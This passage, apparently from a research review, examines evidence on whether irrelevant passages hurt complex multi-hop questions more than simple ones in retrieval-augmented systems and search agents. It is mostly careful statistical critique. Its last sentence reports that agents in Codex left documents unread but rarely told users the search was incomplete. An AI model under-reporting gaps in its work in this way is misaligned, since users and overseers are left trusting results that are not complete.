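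Passages for chain questions are hard to filter because one needed for the second step can look irrelevant to the whole question. The system in *HANRAG* (Sun, Yang and colleagues, 2025) instead checks each passage against the current sub-question. For a parallel question, it writes all the sub-questions at once and searches for each separately. For a chain question, it writes them one at a time, using the earlier answers. Each search fetches ten passages, and a specially trained model discards the irrelevant ones before another model answers.

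Removing the filter lowered accuracy on MuSiQue from 43.2% to 37.8%. With 500 test questions, that drop is just short of significance in an unpaired test (z ≈ 1.7), though a paired test might well find it significant. Accuracy fell much more, to 28.9%, when the system used the original question for every search instead of writing sub-questions. Under exact match, the two losses were closer, at 4.6 and 5.6 points. When Sun and colleagues removed the step that decides when to stop, the system made about 4.6 searches per question instead of 3. Accuracy was 44.3%, so the extra searches did no visible harm while the filter was working.

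If noise does extra harm to complex questions, a system that filters it out should help them most. Sun and colleagues compared HANRAG, which has such a filter, with Adaptive-RAG, an earlier system without one. When both used the same underlying model, HANRAG's accuracy averaged 15.5 points higher on three sets of simple questions, 12.9 points higher on three sets of mostly chain questions, and 12.2 points higher on a set of parallel questions. Simple questions therefore gained at least as much as complex ones. This is only weak evidence against noise doing extra harm to complex questions, because the two systems also differ in how they search, and Sun and colleagues never tested simple questions with only the filter removed.

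### Searching again

Filtering cannot help if the search missed a needed passage, and misses become more common at later hops. In *Diagnosing the Fact-Grounding Gap in Multi-Hop Question Answering*, Mo, Mo and Zhu (2026) had a language model judge whether the passages retrieved so far contained the fact needed at each hop. The needed fact was present at 68.5% of first hops but only 18.5% of fourth hops. Searching again can fill these gaps, but it also adds distractors.

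Mo and colleagues tested this on 2,417 MuSiQue questions with GPT-4.1-mini. At each hop, the model wrote a sub-question and received three passages, which stayed in the input for later hops. In one remedy, the system rephrased the sub-question at every hop and added three more passages. In a targeted version, it did so only at the half of hops where a small classifier predicted that the needed fact was still missing.

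Overall accuracy rose from 51.9% to 54.6% with a fresh search at every hop, and to 55.6% with targeted searches. But on three-hop questions, searching at every hop lowered accuracy by 2.1 points, while targeted searches raised it by 2.1 points. Mo and colleagues conclude that unnecessary passages mislead the model at later hops.

That conclusion rests on few questions. The set has about 760 three-hop questions, so a change of 2.1 points is 16 questions, and Mo and colleagues report no significance test for this group. Their 95% interval for the gain from targeted searching on the whole set is 2.2 to 5.2 points, which implies that about 14% of the answers changed between right and wrong. At that rate, a 2.1-point change on the three-hop questions gives z ≈ 1.5 and p ≈ 0.13, so neither the loss nor the gain is significant. The 4.2-point gap between the two methods would be significant (z ≈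 3) if one was right and the other wrong on the same 14% share of questions, but checking this requires both methods' results for every question.

The other groups do not fit the conclusion well either. On four-hop questions, where searching at every hop adds the most passages, both methods brought similarly large gains. On two-hop questions, searching at every hop did better than targeted searching. It also did better on HotpotQA, raising accuracy from 48.1% to 57.1%, compared with 53.2% for targeted searching. Because the harm appears at three hops but not at four, it looks more like chance than accumulating noise.

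Better selection helped more than extra passages. When the system fetched 20 candidates and kept only the best three, accuracy on MuSiQue reached 60.9% with a search at every hop and 60.3% with targeted searches. This result does not isolate the effect of noise, because the method also found more of the missing passages. On questions where the first search had missed a gold passage, the method raised accuracy by 25.3 points, compared with 8.6 points for adding passages.

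Searching again did not help with what Mo and colleagues call the fact-grounding gap, in which the system has found the gold passage but the judge finds no statement of the needed fact in it. Accuracy on these cases fell by 0.5 points. They attribute 47% of the hops without a usable fact to this gap. A stricter count, which requires the gold passage for that hop, gives 598 of about 3,260, or 18%. On either count, some errors on complex questions come from facts that the passages do not clearly state, and removing distractors would not fix them.

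*Dissecting Agentic RAG* (Shaikh, 2026) tested repeated searching on a larger scale, with 5,000 HotpotQA questions and Qwen2.5-7B. The system writes sub-questions, searches for each, and gives the model all the passages in one final call, so splitting the question affects the search but not the reading. Limiting the system to one search lowered exact match from 53.2% to 46.1%, while two searches did almost as well as five. Shaikh concludes that most of the benefit comes from searching more than once.

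Most of the 7.1-point loss Shaikh reports seems instead to come from searching for the first sub-question but not the second. The version without splitting also searches only once, but it uses the whole question, and on two-hop questions it scored just 1.4 points lower than searching for the parts separately (p = 0.004).

### Reasoning for longer

In Wan and colleagues' tests, step-by-step reasoning removed much of the difficulty that Qwen3-14B had with chain questions when it answered immediately. It is less clear whether longer reasoning would remove the rest.

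*Lost in the Noise* tested seven models that reason at length before answering, and all lost accuracy on MuSiQue when given distractors. DeepSeek-R1 fell from 80% to 69% with random documents and 67% with hard distractors, and gpt-oss-120b fell from 85% to 74% and 64%. Most of the benchmark's distractor texts were longer than 12,000 tokens, so length may account for part of these losses.

The study also grouped questions by how closely the distractors resembled them. Where the resemblance was greater, the models wrote more reasoning and gave fewer correct answers. Longer distractors did not lead to longer reasoning, which rules out input length as the reason for the extra tokens. *Lost in the Noise* takes the link between longer reasoning and lower accuracy as a sign that more reasoning makes accuracy worse when the input is noisy. But the researchers did not vary the amount of reasoning.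 A distractor that closely resembles the question could cause both the longer reasoning and the wrong answer, even if the reasoning helped. To measure the effect of reasoning, they would have to give the same model the same question and passages with different limits on how much it can write.

They also tried to train smaller reasoning models to resist noise. One method rewarded correct answers, and another also rewarded the model for picking out the helpful information in the input. If overlooking needed passages is the main problem with complex questions, the second reward should make a large difference on MuSiQue. The table gives MuSiQue scores with hard distractors, in per cent, including scores from a prompt designed for finding information in large inputs.

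| Model | Unchanged | Special prompt | Reward for answers | Reward for answers and information |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B | 17.5 | 22.0 | 22.4 | 20.5 |
| R1-Distill-Llama-8B | 8.1 | 13.1 | 34.3 | 30.3 |
| Qwen3-30B-A3B | 46.5 | 52.5 | 50.3 | 51.9 |

The additional reward helped on average across the benchmark's eleven tasks, but on MuSiQue two of the three models did better without it. The prompt raised all three models' MuSiQue scores by about five points, although *Lost in the Noise* concludes from its wider results that prompting does not work. The benchmark has only 2,766 questions in total, so gaps of a few points on one task may be due to chance.

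In *CRiT-QA*, Yun, Kwon and Kim (2026) found much smaller losses from distractors on questions that also come from MuSiQue. They rewrote the gold passages with invented facts, so that models could not answer from memory, and then added false chains that branch off from the correct one at different hops. The invented facts alone lowered exact match by 8.2 points for Gemini 2.5 Pro and 10.2 for Qwen2.5-7B, and the false chains lowered it by a further 3.1 and 5.5 points. Gemini's 3.1-point loss is uncertain, because the paper reports its score with both changes as 47.7% in one place and 44.3% in another.

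Gemini's exact match was 44.9% on two-hop questions, 45.1% on three-hop and 40.7% on four-hop, while GPT-4o, which does not reason at length before answering, fell from 43.8% to 36.7% and then 31.9%. Longer reasoning may help on longer chains, but the two models differ in many other ways. These scores also cannot show that noise hurts longer chains more. Four-hop questions come with four false chains and two-hop questions with two, and Yun and colleagues do not report scores by number of hops without the false chains.

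Zhang and colleagues tested only one thinking model and found that distractors hurt its performance on MuSiQue but not on NeoQA. They suggest that distractors may prompt such a model to check its answer more carefully. The question format may also matter, because NeoQA provides answer options that a model with time to reason can check against the passages, while MuSiQue provides none.

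## Evidence from realistic document collections and search agents

In most of the experiments so far, researchers chose the input passages. A working RAG system has to retrieve them itself, which is harder for complex questions because it needs to find every gold passage, not just one.

### Finding the whole set

Errors compound in search as well as in reading. If a search finds each gold passage independently with probability r, it finds all k of them with probability r^k. If r is 0.8, the search finds all the gold passages for 80% of simple questions that need one passage, 64% of questions that need two and 51% of those that need three.

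*HistoriQA-ThirdRepublic* (Pellet, Perez and Puren, 2026) measured this on French parliamentary debates and newspapers from 1887. The table compares its 897 simple questions with 571 complex ones that each need a newspaper article and a passage from the debates. All figures are percentages. The prediction is the square of the average share of gold passages found, and is not in the paper.

| Passages retrieved | Simple: gold passage found | Complex: average share of gold passages found | Complex: both found, predicted | Complex: both found, observed |
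|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 67.8 | 47.8 | 22.8 | 23.3 |
| 5 | 71.6 | 57.4 | 32.9 | 36.3 |
| 10 | 76.4 | 68.6 | 47.1 | 51.5 |

The formula works well here, although the search found both passages slightly more often than predicted. The true success rates may all be higher, because Pellet and colleagues counted only the passages they had used to write each question, and other documents in the collection sometimes support the same answer.

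These figures imply that when the search returned three passages, it found at least one gold passage for about 72% of the complex questions, but both for only 23%. In *The Bottleneck Is Retrieval, Not Reading*, Banerjee, Aijaz and colleagues (2026) found the same kind of gap in a collection of 609 news articles, with questions that need two to four facts. They concluded that search limits accuracy more than reading does when a system retrieves a realistic number of passages, though they tested only 50 questions.

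Retrieving more passages makes it more likely that the input includes all the needed evidence, but it also adds distractors. In the 1887 collection, going from three passages to ten raised the share of complex questions with both gold passages from 23% to 52%. When both are included, an input of three passages has one distractor and an input of ten has eight. Even with ten passages, the share for complex questions was below the 68% that simple questions had with three. Equal coverage for both types therefore requires a longer and noisier input for complex questions.

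### Why one score is not enough

A final accuracy score mixes the effects of missing evidence and noise. If C is the event that the input contains every gold passage,

accuracy = P(C) × P(correct | C) + P(not C) × P(correct | not C).

The second term covers lucky guesses and facts that the model already knew. If we ignore that term, a system that has the full set for 60% of questions and answers 90% of those correctly scores 54%, and so does a system that has the full set for 90% and answers 60% of those correctly. The first system needs better search, while the second may suffer from distractors or may be bad at combining facts. If a developer doubles the number of passages and accuracy stays the same, the gain in coverage may have cancelled out a loss from noise.

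*DetouR* (2026) splits P(C) further, into the probability that the system retrieves all the gold passages at some point and the probability that it then keeps them all for the final input. The split is useful because a filter that removes distractors can also remove a gold passage.

In the 1887 collection, missing evidence could account for nearly the whole accuracy gap between simple and complex questions. With three retrieved passages, the best model, gpt-oss-20b, answered 59% of simple questions and 19% of complex ones correctly. Pellet and colleagues see this gap as a sign that models have trouble integrating several passages, but the search found both gold passages for only 15.5% of all 885 complex questions. The accuracy scores come from a filtered subset of the questions, so they cannot be compared directly with that retrieval rate.

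*Scoring a Set, Not Summing Passage Scores* (2026) compared many search set-ups on complex questions and found that accuracy depended much more on coverage of the evidence than on precision. Precision is the share of retrieved passages that are gold, or one minus the noise ratio. In that study, then, a missing passage mattered more than an extra distractor. The result covers only complex questions, so it provides little evidence about whether noise hurts them more than simple ones.

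### Hop count and the hardest passage to find

Lee, Kwon and Jin (2025), in *GRADE*, tried to separate difficulty in reasoning from difficulty in search. They extracted facts from recent news articles, linked facts that shared a person or thing, and turned chains of two to five facts into questions, with about 200 questions for each length. They then sorted the questions into a grid of 16 cells. The rows are the number of hops. The columns are four levels of search difficulty, defined as

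search difficulty = 1 − (similarity between the question and its least similar gold passage).

Lee and colleagues calculate a question's search difficulty as one minus the similarity of its least similar passage, because missing any one passage can prevent a system from connecting the facts. A question that needs three passages with similarities of 0.8, 0.7 and 0.3 therefore has a search difficulty of 0.7.

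They retrieved ten passages for each question and tested GPT-4o, GPT-4o mini and o1-mini. Average accuracy fell from 0.68 at two hops to 0.48 at five on sports questions, and from 0.58 to 0.49 on health questions. Error rates were generally highest where both kinds of difficulty were high. For o1-mini on sports questions, the error rate was 24% where both were lowest and 57% where both were highest.

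These falls are smaller than compounding would produce. An accuracy of 0.68 at two hops implies a success rate of about 0.82 per hop, which would give an accuracy of 0.38 at five hops. For health, the same calculation gives 0.26, but the observed accuracy was 0.49. Some questions may need fewer steps than their labelled number of hops. One two-hop example asks what condition the actor Matthew Perry experienced because of elevated ketamine levels in his blood. The question already states the first fact in the chain, that he had elevated ketamine levels.

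The rows and columns are also not fully independent. The lowest of five similarities tends to be lower than the lowest of two, so longer chains tend to be harder to search for. Lee and colleagues therefore compared questions with the same number of hops, and found that errors rose with search difficulty for every model, subject and hop count. However, each correlation is based on only four groups of questions, so it has to exceed 0.95 to be significant, and only about a quarter of the 24 correlations do. Still, the lowest similarity predicted errors better than the average similarity for all three models in both subjects, as one would expect if a single missing passage often caused the failure.

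GRADE has no gold-only condition, and the published results do not show which questions had all their gold passages among the ten. The drop from two-hop to five-hop questions could therefore come from missing passages, noise or the reasoning itself.

### When several documents are easier than one

*Strategic Navigation or Stochastic Search?* (2026) found that search agents, which are language models that decide what to search for, read the results and search again, can score higher when the evidence is in several documents than when it is on several pages of one document. People wrote the study's 2,250 questions about 800 PDF documents, including financial filings, legal papers and government reports. Of these, 372 needed evidence from more than one page. Five models averaged 75.7% on the 186 questions whose pages were in different documents and 61.2% on the 186 whose pages were in the same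 document. The gap is about three standard errors, so chance is an unlikely explanation.

The paper's tentative explanation is that questions spanning several documents often ask for an explicit comparison, such as which of two events comes first, and this gives the task a clear structure. A question about a single document may require linking distant sections in a subtler way. HotpotQA's comparison questions have a similar advantage because they usually name both subjects.

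Comparison questions can also be easier to guess. One asks whether a lesson plan on firearms or one on the New Mexico justice system suggests a lower instructor ratio. Because the question names both documents, a model that found neither would still be right half the time by guessing.

When the pages came from the same document, accuracy fell from 72% for the pages most similar in content to 35% for the least similar, although that group had only 23 questions. The number of pages between them made hardly any difference. When the pages came from different documents, accuracy fell only from 80% to 72% as the content became less similar.

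The number of documents is therefore a poor measure of difficulty. Any comparison of ready-made questions has the same problem, because simple and complex questions differ in topic, wording and answer format as well as in the number of facts they need. A question that needs three facts may, for instance, also be about a more obscure subject. Scores on such questions can show how often a system fails and whether its search found the evidence, but they can't establish that the number of facts, let alone noise, caused the difference between simple and complex questions.

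Comparing different systems on the same questions gives better evidence. GPT-5 scored 25% on questions that span documents with OpenAI's ready-made file search, but 74% as an agent that could search up to nine times. Its score on all questions rose less, from 50% to 78%. This pattern would be expected if the file search often missed one of the documents needed, although the agent also had the advantage of seeing images of the pages. Gemini 3 Pro showed no such difference, scoring 75% with Google's file search and 73% as an agent.

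The study also classified 3,273 errors made by agents. In 36% the agent had not found the right document, in 23% it had the right document but the wrong page, in 29% it had the right page but gave a wrong answer, and in the rest it declined to answer. Search failures were more common among weaker models. Claude Sonnet 4.5 failed to find the right document for 4% of questions and misread the right page for about 9%. Most of the questions needed only one page, so these figures do not show whether complex questions produce a different mix of errors.

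### The strongest models of 2026

Some well-known tests of long inputs don't measure how well a model combines many facts, even though they appear to. In MRCR, a long conversation contains the same request several times, and the model must reproduce one particular response, as LLM Stats' *OpenAI-MRCR* explains. In the "eight-needle" version, the request appears eight times and the model needs only one of the responses, so the test is closer to a simple question with seven very hard distractors.

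The best models now do extremely well on it. OpenAI's September 2026 model announcement, *GPT-6 Astra*, reports that the model scored 100% on inputs of 256,000 to 512,000 tokens and 96.3% on inputs of up to a million. The company's previous model, GPT-5.6 Sol, scored 91.5% and 73.8%. So hard distractors can do very little damage to a single lookup, even when the input is hundreds of times longer than in an ordinary RAG system.

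GraphWalks comes closer to testing chains. The input lists the links of a large network, and the model must either find every item that links directly to a given one or follow links outwards step by step. Agentpedia, citing Anthropic's system card, gives Claude Mythos 5 an F1 of 97.5 on the direct task and 79.4 on the step-by-step task with inputs of a million tokens. The direct task also requires collecting several items, so the number of items alone probably does not explain the gap. The step-by-step score was 91.1 with inputs of 256,000 tokens, so longer inputs still hurt a task with several steps.

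BrowseComp tests whether agents can locate facts that are hard to find on the web. OpenAI reports a score of 91.5% for GPT-6 Astra, and R&D World (2026) lists 88.0% for Mythos 5 working alone and 93.3% for a team of agents. Because the agents search the live web, these scores don't separate search failures from reading failures. *BrowseComp-Plus* (2025) therefore pairs BrowseComp questions with a fixed collection of about 100,000 documents, which includes the evidence for each question and many hard distractors.

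In *CORE*, Vuong, Pham and colleagues (2026) tested search software for agents on this collection and two larger ones. These are the results for GPT-5.4 with their own software. Recall is the average share of relevant documents that the agent retrieved.

| Collection | Documents | Questions | Accuracy | Recall |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BrowseComp-Plus | 100,000 | 830 | 94.9% | 94.5% |
| BrowseComp-Wikipedia | 6 million | 232 | 51.3% | 57.9% |
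| BrowseComp-Plus on the ClimbMix web collection | 553 million | 57 | 68.4% | 20.4% |

Recall is low in the largest collection because many documents repeat the same facts, and an agent does not need all of them. In the Wikipedia version, accuracy and recall are both low even though the questions have an average of only 1.7 relevant documents each, presumably because those documents are difficult to find.

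The software made a large difference to GPT-5.4's score on BrowseComp-Plus. The model scored only 84.7% with an older system, Tongyi DeepResearch, whose searches returned about eight times as much text. Less noise may have helped the newer system, but the older system's recall was also 13 points lower, so the agent had less of the evidence.

*Diagnosing Search Behavior and Failure Modes in Long-Horizon Search Agents* (2026) suggests that finding the evidence is the main factor in accuracy. Across the agents it compared, accuracy correlated at 0.99 with recall, but at only 0.16 with the amount of text in the final input. However, agents that search well may also read well, and the amount of text is only a rough measure of noise.

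### More facts, lower scores

None of these BrowseComp results are broken down by the number of facts needed. *Clean Scores, Buried Evidence, and Confident Wrong* (Sánchez, 2026) gives that breakdown for six flagship models, including GPT-5.6 Sol, Claude Fable 5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro. The models acted as financial analysts working with a folder of invented documents. In one condition the folder held only the documents needed for the answer, and in the other it held the full collection. The questions needed two to five linked lookups, by the designers' count, and each model attempted each question three times.

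The table pools the published results of all six models. The last column is the full-folder accuracy as a share of the gold-only accuracy.

| Lookups | Questions | Gold documents only | Full folder | Share kept |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 8 | 100% | 97% | 97% |
| 3 | 9 | 93% | 80% | 86% |
| 4 | 17 | 84% | 70% | 83% |
| 5 | 7 | 66% | 57% | 86% |

Scores still fell as the number of lookups grew, and most of that drop occurred even when the models were given no irrelevant documents. The full folder lowered accuracy by 3 points at two lookups and by 9 to 14 points at three or more. If the loss at two lookups had compounded at the same rate, the models would have kept about 93% of their accuracy at five lookups, but they kept 86%.

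This fits the claim that noise hurts complex questions more, but the evidence is limited. Only seven questions have five lookups, so one question can change that row's result by 14 points. The loss also did not keep growing beyond three lookups. Sánchez found that several of the study's conclusions depended on how the automatic grader marked the answers, and that two of the 41 questions were faulty.

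The full folder changed the task as well as the amount of noise, because the agents had to find the right documents in it. Fable 5 used up its search budget on 55% of its attempts there and had to answer with what it had. Sánchez notes that a wrong answer alone does not show which part of the process failed.

*AgentHop* (2026) separates search from reading more clearly, using questions about scientific papers. All 19 models found the needed evidence less often when a question required two papers than when it required one. Some models were also less accurate on two-paper questions even after finding the evidence, with a drop of 17 points for MiniMax-M2.7 and 11 points for Kimi-K2.5. Gemma-4-31B, in contrast, had trouble mainly with search. It found both papers only 52% of the time, but when it did, it answered 86% of the questions correctly.

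Not every study shows this pattern. *SciExplore* (2026), which also tests agents on scientific research, found no correlation between the number of retrieval hops and difficulty, although agents that searched more often scored higher. A chain of easy searches may give an agent less trouble than one document it cannot find.

The hardest questions require finding every matching document in a collection. *MExAS* (2026) gave such tasks to GPT-6.1 Sol and Claude Opus 5.5. In one task with 290,956 documents, GPT-6.1 Sol looked at 295, wrote rules to pick out matches, refined them over several rounds and returned 3,260 documents. Opus 5.5 divided the collection into 179 parts and had smaller models label the documents. The agents' rules often missed some answers. Agents running in Codex, OpenAI's coding tool, left documents unread but rarely told the user that the search was incomplete.
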